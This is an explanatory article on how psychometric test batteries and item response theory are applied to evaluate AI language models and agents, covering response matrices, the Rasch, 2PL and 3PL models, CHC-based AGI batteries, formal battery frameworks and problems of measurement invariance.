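# Psychometric test batteries and capability curves in AI evaluation

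## What a test battery is and how item response theory scores it

A test battery is a set of tests that an examiner gives together to measure one or more abilities. Examiners can't observe an ability like reasoning directly, so they infer it from the test taker's answers. Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that psychologists built for this inference. It uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. Researchers now apply batteries and IRT to AI systems, especially language models, whose developers usually report results as a percentage of correct answers.

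AI evaluation uses the vocabulary of testing with small changes. An item is one question or task with its own score. An agent is the AI system under test, which may be a language model alone or one inside a scaffold, the program that supplies it with tools, prompts and retries. A benchmark is a published set of items with a scoring rule, and it usually yields one average score per agent.

A battery is a set of tests usually given as a unit, with scores on scales that make them easy to compare or combine, according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). A single benchmark can therefore be one test in a battery, and some products called benchmarks are themselves batteries. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) describe one such case, ProofGrid, in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. It has 15 tasks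 in which a language model writes logical proofs, checks them, or reconstructs missing parts. They gave it to 24 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, which consistently placed in the bottom half even though it had scored 99.5% on the 2025 edition of the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

### The response matrix

Every evaluation produces a table of raw results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix. It has one row per agent and one column per item, and each cell holds the agent's result on that item. Most cells hold a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, but some benchmarks use fractions to record partial credit or the share of repeated runs that succeeded.

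The lab's collection includes a matrix of 48 language models by 12,257 questions for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and one of 14 agents by 812 tasks for WebArena, which tests agents' ability to use websites. Both matrices have far more items than test-takers, whereas human tests tend to have many people and at most a few hundred items.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a row. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to fix, has 134 rows in the same collection, and each row is a language model together with its scaffold. An ability estimated from such a row therefore describes the pair, and a better search strategy in the scaffold can raise it without any change to the model.

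The table is often incomplete. The one for LiveCodeBench, a growing set of programming-contest problems, covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of its cells hold a result. Older models took the 713 or 880 problems that existed when their developers tested them, while newer models took all 1,055. The models with missing results are mostly the weaker ones, so the results are not missing at random.

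### Why a plain average can mislead

The average across a row is the ordinary benchmark score. It works as a ranking when every agent has attempted every item and the items are about equally informative. Take away the first condition and it can fail badly. Suppose one agent takes only easy items and gets 73% of them right, while another takes only hard ones and gets 27%. The averages favour the first agent, yet the second may be the more able of the two. (The numbers come from the formula below, in a case where it is.)

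It is harder to say how much harm this does in practice. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates answers from agents with known abilities, then checks whether averages or IRT recover the true ranking. In its control condition, every agent answers every item and the items differ moderately in difficulty, so averaging should do well. But the simulated answers come from one of the IRT formulas, which favours IRT.

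The mix of item difficulties is a second problem, even when the matrix is complete. Two agents that differ a lot on hard items can look tied if nearly all the items are easy. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark score as a weighted average over difficulty, with weights that depend on where the benchmark's items fall. They estimated item difficulties for 25 well-known benchmarks and compared each with an even spread. In 10 of them, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. An even spread is a neutral reference when nobody has said which difficulties matter, though Sun and colleagues grant that it isn't the right target for every purpose.

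Scores that Arkoudas and Batzoglou report for two 2025 models illustrate the size of the effect. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that most strong models of the time could solve, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, they scored 49% and 94% respectively. Part of that gap must come from the switch from answers to proofs, and the averages alone can't separate this from the effect.

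The same problem arises in the columns. Sun and colleagues object to using the share of agents that fail an item as its difficulty, because that share ignores which agents failed. An item that only weak agents attempted will look harder than it is. The objection is strongest when the matrix has missing entries. If every agent has attempted every item and the simplest IRT model holds, the failure rate and the estimated difficulty rank the items in the same order, and IRT adds only the spacing between them.

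### The three formulas

IRT replaces the average with a statement about each cell of the matrix: the chance that this agent succeeds on this item. The simplest version bears the name of Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician who published it in 1960:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P is the chance of success, θ (theta) is the agent's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is a constant, about 2.718. P depends only on the difference θ − b. An item's difficulty is the ability at which an agent has exactly a 50% chance of success.

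An agent with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of succeeding on an item with b = −1, because the difference θ − b is 2, e^(−2) is 0.135, and 1/1.135 is 0.88. With b = 0 the difference is 1 and the chance falls to 73%. With b = 2 the difference is −1 and the chance is 27%. The table adds three more agents on the same items.

| Agent | Item with b = −1 | Item with b = 0 | Item with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
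| θ = −1 | 50% | 27% | 5% |
| θ = 0 | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| θ = 1 | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| θ = 2 | 95% | 88% | 50% |

This table shows why the earlier comparison was misleading. An agent with θ = 0 that took only items like the first would average 73%, while a more able agent with θ = 1 that took only items like the last would average 27%. The Rasch formula accounts for item difficulty, so it still ranks the second agent higher.

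The Rasch model treats all items as equally sharp. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, drops that restriction:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The new symbol a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near b. With a = 2 on all three items, the agent with θ = 1 has chances of 98%, 88% and 12%. With a = 0.5, the chances are 73%, 62% and 38%. An evaluator learns little about which of two agents is better from an item with low discrimination, because both agents have similar chances on it.

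Multiple-choice questions need one more correction, since even an agent with no relevant ability gets some right. The three-parameter model, 3PL, adds a floor:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that an agent of very low ability succeeds, which is about 0.25 if it guesses blindly among four options. This floor raises the chance of success from 27% to 45% for the agent with θ = 1 on the item with b = 2 and a = 1. It also changes the meaning of b, because an agent whose ability equals the difficulty now succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The floor makes little sense for tasks where luck doesn't help. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) makes this point about video games, where a player that presses buttons at random scores poorly.

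Evaluators currently use all three formulas on language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits each of them to 53 response matrices, covering a mathematics benchmark in 11 languages and a knowledge benchmark in seven languages and six subject domains. In every such study, the evaluator starts without knowing θ, b, a and c, and looks for the values that best fit the whole matrix.

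For a person, a 27% chance of answering an item correctly is always somewhat hypothetical, because nobody can answer the same question a hundred times without remembering it. If a language model's settings allow some randomness in its answers, an evaluator can give it the same item repeatedly, with no memory between attempts, and count the successes. Sun and colleagues did this up to 32 times per item. With the randomness switched off, a language model often gives the same answer every time, and then the 27% can only describe how often an agent of that ability succeeds across many items of that difficulty.

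### When a count of correct answers is enough

The choice between the Rasch model and the 2PL decides whether the ordinary benchmark score is a fair summary. Write y for an agent's result on an item (1 or 0) and S for its total number of correct answers. Under the Rasch model, and provided the answers are independent once ability is given, the logarithm of the probability of the agent's whole row is

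θ·S − Σ y·b − Σ ln(1 + e^(θ − b))

where each sum runs over the items the agent took. Ability meets the agent's answers only in the first term, and there only through the total. Two agents that took the same items and got the same number right therefore receive the same θ, whichever items those were. Statisticians call S a sufficient statistic. Under the 2PL the first term becomes θ·Σ a·y, so a success on a sharp item counts for more than a success on a blunt one, and the plain count throws information away.

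Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* also shows the converse. Among models in which the chance of success depends only on θ − b, the Rasch model is the only one where the number of correct answers contains all the information the answers give about ability. Anyone who ranks agents by average score and believes the ranking uses all the information in the answers is therefore assuming the Rasch model, knowingly or not.

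Psychometricians have argued for decades about what to do when the Rasch model doesn't fit. Rasch's followers treat the model as a requirement and would remove any item that violates it, because they think the item is measuring something else. Their opponents reply that items differ in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker test-takers, that no data set fits any model perfectly, and that removing items wastes information when a slightly more complex formula would describe them. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes both positions and takes the pragmatic approach of using the simpler model where it fits adequately. That seems right for AI benchmarks, because few benchmark developers wrote their items with a Rasch model in mind, and removing every item that doesn't fit could leave a test of something narrower than the original subject.

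### Item curves and agent curves

Each column of the table shows how the chance of answering one item correctly rises with ability. For the hardest item, it rises from 5% to 12%, 27% and then 50%. Plotting these chances against ability, θ, gives the item curve, which psychologists call the item characteristic curve. The curve is S-shaped, and b sets its position while a sets its steepness. Averaging the item curves of all the items in a benchmark gives a benchmark curve, which shows how the expected score rises with ability.

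Along a row, the agent stays the same and its chance of success falls as difficulty rises, from 88% to 73% to 27%. Plotting these values against b gives the agent curve. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo took this curve from psychology, where it is called the person characteristic curve, and renamed it for AI. If an agent's ability θ is 4, its curve crosses 50% at difficulty 4, so θ can be read off the horizontal axis.

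The two curves look like mirror images under the Rasch model, but drawing an item curve requires results from many agents. One agent's results on many items are enough to draw an agent curve if the item difficulties come from outside the matrix, for example from how long each task takes a skilled person.

Real agent curves also vary in ways that the Rasch formula doesn't capture. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compare a calculator that multiplies only even numbers with one that multiplies any numbers until they are too long for its display. Both fail on many problems, but the first fails on easy and hard problems alike, while the second fails on the harder ones, so its agent curve stays high and then drops steeply. Because a single θ doesn't distinguish such agents, they propose a separate measure, generality, for how closely an agent's successes and failures follow difficulty.

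### What the models assume

All three formulas give each agent a single number, which amounts to assuming that one dimension of ability accounts for the results. With a fixed set of items, that has a strong consequence: if one agent has a higher θ than another, its chance of success is higher on every item, without exception. (The 2PL and 3PL keep this property as long as every a is positive.)

Actual results can contradict it. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of only seven correct answers. OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in the right order, and Smaug was better at logical deductions about three objects. Luo and colleagues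 picked the pair as an illustration, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

By contrast, *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that one dimension may suit language models better than it suits people, because the models all start from the same training task of predicting text from the internet. The two positions are compatible, because one ability could explain most of the differences between agents and still miss the ones that matter when choosing between two closely matched agents.

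The second assumption is local independence: once an agent's ability and the items' parameters are fixed, success on one item should carry no further information about success on another. The agent with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on an item with b = 0, so it should get two such items both right 0.73 × 0.73, or about 53%, of the time. If both questions depend on the same reading passage, a single misreading can make the agent miss both, and the true figure is closer to 73%. Stanford AIMS Lab lists shared passages and shared prompt templates among the common causes of this dependence. An analysis that ignores it counts one piece of evidence as two and overstates the precision of its θ estimate. Evaluators can check for dependence by testing whether responses to pairs of items remain correlated after accounting for ability.

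Finally, an item's curve has to rise, meaning that more able agents should do better on the item than less able ones. In the 2PL, this requires a positive a. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo expect well-chosen problems to meet this condition and treat a negative a as a warning. Often the item is at fault. If the answer key is wrong, agents that solve the problem correctly lose the point and some weaker ones gain it. An automatic grader that rejects "$7.00" because the key has "7" can have a similar effect. A falling curve can also reflect a real but different skill, which is a reason to inspect an odd item before deleting it.

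### Fixing the zero and the unit

A response matrix doesn't determine where zero ability lies. Adding 10 to every agent's θ and every item's b leaves each difference θ − b unchanged. An agent with θ = 11 on items with b = 9, 10 and 12 still succeeds 88%, 73% and 27% of the time. More data can't show which version is right, so the evaluator has to choose where to put zero. The usual options, according to Truong and Koyejo, are to make the abilities or the difficulties sum to zero, fix one item at b = 0, or assume from the start that abilities scatter around zero.

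The unit of the scale is also arbitrary in the 2PL, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a again leaves the chances unchanged. The usual convention is to set the standard deviation of the abilities to 1. The Rasch model instead fixes the unit by holding a at 1 for all items.

These choices limit what a reported θ can mean. If θ = 0 is the average of the agents in the study, adding stronger agents lowers the θ of every original agent, even though their abilities haven't changed. Values from two separate studies can't be compared until someone links the scales. An agent with θ = 2 is also not "twice as able" as one with θ = 1, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

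Differences in θ have a clearer meaning, at least under the Rasch model. A gap of one unit multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.7 on every item, easy or hard. In the 2PL the multiplier is e^a, which varies by item, so the same gap in θ changes the odds more on some items than on others. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that the 2PL assumes even spacing, while a Rasch scale derives it from the data. It adds that AI evaluators can run each agent many times on each item, estimate the chances of success directly, and check whether the spacing is the same across items. Examiners of people have never been able to do this.

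### Reliability and validity

Two older terms from testing, reliability and validity, apply to any score, whether an average or a θ. Reliability is consistency over repeated applications of the same procedure. For an agent, the obvious check is to rerun the battery with different random seeds and see whether the score changes. Validity, in NCME's definition, is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Truong and Koyejo prefer a stricter definition from the Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in the scores. Validity is a matter of degree in NCME's definition, whereas in Borsboom's a test is either valid or not, and evaluators may be wrong about which.

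A score can be reliable without being valid, even when the statistical model fits well. If a benchmark's programming problems also appear in the agents' training data, the results may closely fit a single scale that measures memorisation.

Luo and colleagues found that some language models did relatively well on items whose correct answer was, for instance, "No", while others did relatively well on items with a different correct answer. When they removed the estimated contribution of these tendencies from the scores, two models whose totals were only 14 correct answers apart moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking of 1,348 models. Items with different correct answers may also differ in content, which could explain part of the effect. But a fixed leaning towards "No" would recur on every rerun, so no reliability check would detect it.

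## Choosing the tasks for a battery

An evaluator has to choose the items before collecting a response matrix, and the choice limits what an estimated ability can mean. Researchers began by giving machines psychologists' tests. Some later proposals keep only the rules for designing a good test, and others keep the list of human abilities but use new tasks to measure them.

### Human intelligence tests and universal tests

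In *What Is Artificial Intelligence? Psychometric AI as an Answer* (2003), Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski made the most direct proposal for borrowing tests from psychology. They defined Psychometric AI as the effort to build systems that do at least solidly on all established and validated tests of intelligence and mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical ability as well as IQ tests. Their example was PERI, a robot that solved block-design puzzles from the Wechsler adult intelligence test, in which the test taker arranges coloured blocks to copy a pattern. These tests are useful in practice because psychologists have already given them to many people, so a machine's score can be compared with human scores.

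The word "all" in that definition is important. In the same year, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe published *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests*. Their program of about 960 lines scored close to the human average on several IQ tests, but it could do nothing else. One test, or a few of the same kind, can't distinguish such a program from a capable agent.

In *Universal Psychometrics* (2014), José Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and M. Victoria Hernández-Lloreda sought tests for any agent, whether a person, another animal, a program or some combination. A test with that scope can't assume language, eyesight or a human working speed, and it can't base an item's difficulty on the share of people who fail it. They turned to algorithmic information theory, which ties a problem's complexity to the length of the shortest program that solves it. The C-test, a set of letter-series problems, has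 difficulties computed this way. Universal tests allow comparisons between very different agents without making people the standard, but their tasks are abstract. Success on artificial sequences is weak evidence of ability in programming or writing until someone shows that the two are correlated.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that when a developer knows a test in advance, a machine's high score can reflect the developer's reasoning rather than its own. A person taking an intelligence test has to work out the answers on the spot, but a developer who knows the test can work out how to solve it and put the solution into the program, or collect enough training data to cover it. Sanghi and Dowe's program is a clear example, since they studied the question types and wrote code for each.

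Chollet therefore proposed borrowing the principles behind human tests instead of the tests themselves. Psychologists use batteries instead of single tasks, choose tasks that the test taker hasn't practised, and check reliability and validity. Chollet applied these principles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which the test taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and he kept some of the puzzles private. He also listed the knowledge that the puzzles assume, such as counting and the idea of an object, so that people and machines would start with roughly the same knowledge.

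Private items stop a developer from storing the answers, but anyone can still generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on them because the format is public. The objection therefore applies to some degree to any battery that stays in use for long, including ARC.

### Batteries built on a theory of human abilities

Besides following good design principles, an evaluator has to choose which abilities to cover, and can take a list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists derived the theory by factor analysis, which uses a few unobserved dimensions to explain the correlations among many test scores. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

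The best-known CHC battery for machines comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The battery covers ten domains worth ten points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

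| Domain | Examples of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a document, find typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a rule, plan a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list, follow a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
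| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid false claims | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describe a picture, rotate a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, copy and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The profiles are more informative than the two totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for these two models, both now old, so the table can't show how current agents would score.

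An advantage of a fixed list is that a developer can't pass by excelling in a convenient subset of domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that nobody can narrow the ten domains after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision. It also distinguishes this breadth, which is coverage of many domains, from coping with new conditions inside a domain, which was Chollet's main concern.

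Hendrycks and colleagues address the problem of known tests. They specify tasks and give examples but don't fix a data set, and they usually treat success on any existing data set as necessary but not sufficient. To catch developers who train on test material, they advise rephrasing questions or using similar new ones. This makes the battery harder to game but somewhat less reliable. People do the grading, using the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores, so a change from 57 to 60 could come from a new grader or new questions.

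The theory also leaves more choices open than the table shows. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. The list includes smell, touch and movement, which the machine battery omits because it is meant to measure the mind and not sensors or limbs. McGrew's list also treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the machine battery splits it into two. If these two were combined, leaving nine equally weighted domains, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%.

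That is a small change, but other choices within the same theory matter far more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five domains from CHC, grades each as 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives half of the total weight to the sensory and motor domain. An agent with top marks in the four cognitive domains and no sensory or motor ability scores 0.5 overall. A similar agent that could also see and hear could score close to 100% in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. Both batteries draw on the same psychological theory, so we can't use the theory to decide which total is right.

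*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the theory used as the starting point is anthropocentric. This objection is fairly weak against a definition that openly takes an educated adult as its standard, but stronger if someone uses the score to predict what an agent can do in the world. Google DeepMind drew more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science for its own list of ten faculties. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the list along with a public competition to build the tests, since the abilities still had to be turned into test items.

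### Adding up the domains

A sum lets strength in one domain pay for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves: an agent could reach 90% while storing no new memories, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to change the total instead. He replaces the ordinary average of the domain scores s with the generalised mean,

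M(p) = ((1/n) Σ s^p)^(1/p)

where n is the number of domains and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single low score can drag almost to zero. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% (the total he works from) to 24%.

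The second figure depends mostly on how Fourati handles GPT-5's zero in one domain. For p at or below 0, the formula needs every score to be positive, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. Using 1% instead raises GPT-5's result from 24% to about 36%, although a grader who awards whole points out of ten could not distinguish 1% from zero. The idea of penalising uneven profiles is still reasonable.

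Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. For GPT-4 he uses BIG-Bench Extra Hard instead. These comparisons are weak support, because an easier set of puzzles would have matched the ordinary average just as well.

### Chojecki's formal batteries

Przemyslaw Chojecki aims to define a battery mathematically, with enough precision that evaluators can prove things about scores. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), a battery has eight parts. The last column below applies them to an imagined battery for agents that book travel online.

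| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Tasks | 40 booking requests |
| F | Families that group the tasks | Flights, hotels, refunds, changes |
| S | Scoring rule for each task, from 0 to 1 | Share of the request fulfilled |
| Q* | Quality that counts as success | 0.9 on every task |
| μ | Rule for sampling tasks and conditions | Each task equally often |
| D | Changes to the environment, called drifts | Renamed buttons, new page layouts |
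| Π | Random seeds | Five runs per condition |
| R | Accounting of resources | Time, computing cost, human help |

A typical benchmark release describes its tasks and scoring but leaves much of the rest implicit. If two reports state all eight parts, readers can compare them or see why they aren't comparable. Chojecki also requires at least five tasks in each family, sampling that covers every intended size of drift, and resource accounting that doesn't change while agents compete on a leaderboard. The scoring rules must also be proper, meaning that an agent can't gain by misreporting its confidence.

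Chojecki's autonomy score combines ten measures: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, accuracy of the agent's beliefs, tool use, self-revision, coordination with other agents, physical action, and economic output. By his own mapping, the last five have no direct counterpart among the CHC domains. He argues that people usually define AGI by results, so a battery should test what an agent reliably does with tools and other agents. His list is more relevant than the CHC domains to an evaluator deciding whether to delegate work, but it is less useful for learning what the language model itself can do, because it describes the agent including its scaffold.

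The score is a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. But in Chojecki's illustrative table of invented results, an agent with no self-revision gets a total of 0.40, although the formula gives 0.

The sequel, *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025), sets out four axioms for any such score:

- Relabelling or reordering equivalent tasks leaves the score unchanged.
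- An agent that does better, without becoming more uneven across families or more expensive, doesn't get a lower score.
- Reaching the success threshold more often raises the score, and the score is most sensitive near the threshold.
- The score treats families symmetrically and penalises success concentrated in a few of them.

Chojecki gives a formula meant to satisfy all four. It takes the weighted average of performance across families, subtracts λ times the variance of the family averages, and then subtracts a penalty for resource use. Suppose two families have equal weight, there is no resource penalty, and performance is the average score. With λ = 1, an agent that scores 0.6 in both families gets 0.60. An agent that scores 0.9 and 0.3 has the same average but a variance of 0.09, so it gets 0.51.

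A large λ breaks the third axiom, though. With λ = 2, the uneven agent scores 0.42. If it improves from 0.9 to 1.0 in its stronger family and stays at 0.3 in the other, its score drops to 0.405. Chojecki's proof treats the effect on the variance as negligible, which isn't true for an agent this uneven. λ needs to be small enough that improvement never lowers the score.

### What the space of batteries adds

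Chojecki then treats every possible battery as a point in one space, which he calls a moduli space. Batteries that differ only in task order, labels or units count as the same point. The distance between two distinct points depends on the batteries' success thresholds, mix of resources and joint distribution of scores across tasks.

Measuring the distance between batteries lets evaluators draw conclusions about tests that nobody has run. If an agent's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, its scores on two batteries a distance d apart can differ by at most L × d. With L = 2 and d = 0.05, an agent that scores 0.85 on one battery must score at least 0.75 on the other. Testing the agent on a panel of batteries spread densely enough over the space would then establish its score on every battery to within a known error. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), a shorter synthesis,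 concludes that the members of a good panel are far apart, because near neighbours add little information. It also defines an agent's ability in each family as its worst result over all the batteries in that family, which is much stricter than an average.

The theorem depends on an assumption that is doubtful for language models. A small change of wording can turn a success into a failure, which implies a large L and a bound too loose to be useful. For the geometric-mean score, Chojecki gets a finite L by replacing very low values with a positive floor. His bound on L is inversely proportional to the floor, so a floor of one millionth can make L very large.

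A more basic difficulty is that the distance in the theorem depends partly on how the agent's scores are distributed on each of the two batteries. An evaluator has to run the second battery to learn its score distribution, and after that no longer needs the bound. Avoiding this problem would require predicting from the content of two batteries how similar their results will be. Chojecki lists something close to this, an approximate map of real benchmarks, as future empirical work.

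None of the three papers tests the framework on data. The first evaluates no real agents and labels its results table as synthetic, the second consists of definitions and proofs, and the third states that it neither generated nor analysed any data sets. The eight-part definition is still useful as a checklist for reporting. The claim that a finite panel can certify general ability is a theorem that depends on a condition nobody has checked.

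### Whether human tests measure the same thing in a machine

A further problem with borrowing human tests is that psychologists validated them on people, and better weights or axioms can't fix that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* separates the independent origin of CHC theory from the later choices about adapting, weighting and certifying tests for AI. The century of evidence behind the theory doesn't support those later choices.

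Psychologists say an item has measurement invariance if its item response theory parameters stay the same when the test takers change. Suppose an item has difficulty 0 for people but difficulty 2 for language models. Under the Rasch model, a person with ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time, and a language model with the same ability succeeds 27% of the time. An evaluator who scores the language model with the human difficulties will underestimate its ability. If the shift in difficulty differs from item to item, the total score depends on which items are in the test, and no single adjustment will correct it.

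One clear failure comes from personality questionnaires. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Tom Sühr and colleagues found that language models often agreed with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. The models' answers also didn't separate into the five personality factors that psychologists find in people. Questionnaires ask for self-descriptions, so these results don't directly apply to ability tests, which have right and wrong answers.

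*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, 2024) tested people and three GPT models on letter-string analogies (if "abc" changes to "abd", what does "ijk" change to?), then repeated the problems with the alphabet in an unfamiliar order. People continued to do well, while the models' scores fell sharply. This suggests that the models' scores on the original problems partly reflected familiarity with the ordinary alphabet.

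Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the altered problems require counting positions in the new alphabet, which these models did poorly. When they let GPT-4 run code to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people. If they are right, the models could form the analogy, and the altered items mainly measured counting in the models and analogy in people, so the same score still meant different things for the two groups. The models in both studies are several generations old, and newer ones may do far better on these items, but higher scores alone wouldn't show that the items measure the same ability in both groups.

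Hendrycks and colleagues call the same problem in their own battery "capability contortions". A language model with a very long context window can answer questions about weeks of documents by keeping them all in view. A person who answered the same questions would be showing long-term memory, but the model is rereading the documents and loses them when the context ends. An evaluator has to clear the context between the learning session and the test to tell memory from rereading. Similarly, an agent that looks up facts with a search tool can pass a knowledge test even if the language model inside it often makes facts up.

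Comparison with humans can also mislead even when each domain is measured well. In people, abilities tend to rise together, so a psychologist can expect someone who excels at mathematics to have at least an ordinary memory. GPT-5 scored ten points for mathematics and zero for memory storage, so the same inference fails for it. An evaluator who wants to use a human test therefore needs results from people and agents on the same items, and should check that the order of difficulty is roughly the same for both. Even if it is, people and agents may solve the items differently, and the evaluator would still need altered versions like Lewis and Mitchell's to find out.

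## Fitting an item response model to benchmark results

After the agents have attempted the chosen items, the evaluator fits one of the IRT formulas to the results. Researchers first did this for language technology in 2016 and have since disagreed about nearly every step, including which items to keep and what the fitted ability means.

### Getting a result for every item

Leaderboards and papers usually publish one average per agent, which isn't enough to reconstruct a response matrix. Running every agent again is expensive, so researchers have begun to pool existing detailed results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should publish a result for every item, and built a repository called OpenEval to collect these results. It holds more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets, with over 8 million scored responses.

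*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common file format for evaluation results and a shared database covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The format accepts average scores without item-level results, so only part of the database is usable for IRT.

Pooling can introduce errors of its own. Batzner and colleagues reran some benchmarks and compared their results with the official ones, item by item. For one benchmark, both sets had 1,000 examples with the same identification numbers, but no example appeared in both. A software library had changed the order of the rows, so the same random sampling picked different examples. An evaluator who matched the results by number would have put answers to different questions in the same column.

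In another case, the official results for the language model Pythia-6.9B on a reasoning benchmark consisted of empty answers, all scored zero. The model's text had begun with a line break, and the evaluation program cut off each answer at the first line break. Including those zeros in an IRT fit would lower the model's estimated ability.

### Items that every agent passes or fails

If every agent fails an item, raising the item's difficulty b under the Rasch model always makes those failures more likely, so the best estimate of b is infinite. If every agent passes, the best estimate is minus infinity. In the 2PL, the discrimination a is also undetermined.

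The simplest remedy is to drop items that every system passes or every system fails. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo counted an AI technique as successful on an Atari game if it matched or beat the human score. They dropped seven of the 49 games because no technique succeeded and one because every technique did.

The alternative is to keep the items and add a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) did this for 29 language datasets in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*. Across those datasets, 4% of the items had unanimous results, and refitting the model without them barely changed the discriminations of most datasets.

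Items that every agent passed or every agent failed don't help to rank the agents in the study, but an evaluator should still report how many there are and keep the ones that every agent failed, because a stronger agent may solve some of them next year.

### Choosing a formula and estimating it

If the evaluator already knew every agent's ability, fitting an item would be easy: plot the successes and failures in its column against θ and find the S-shaped curve that fits best. If the item parameters were known instead, the same could be done for each agent. In practice both are unknown. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used a method from the statistician Allan Birnbaum that alternates between the two problems:

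1. Give each agent a starting ability, such as its number of correct answers.
2. Estimate the item parameters as if those abilities were right.
3. Estimate the abilities again as if the new item parameters were right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle or a fixed number of rounds is over.

They recommend repeating the whole fit from different starting values to see whether the answers agree.

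Vania and colleagues used variational inference, which approximates the full range of plausible parameter values with simpler distributions and works well on large matrices. They first tried a very wide prior for the item parameters, as earlier researchers had, but some fits failed. A narrower prior, with a standard deviation of 1, solved the problem.

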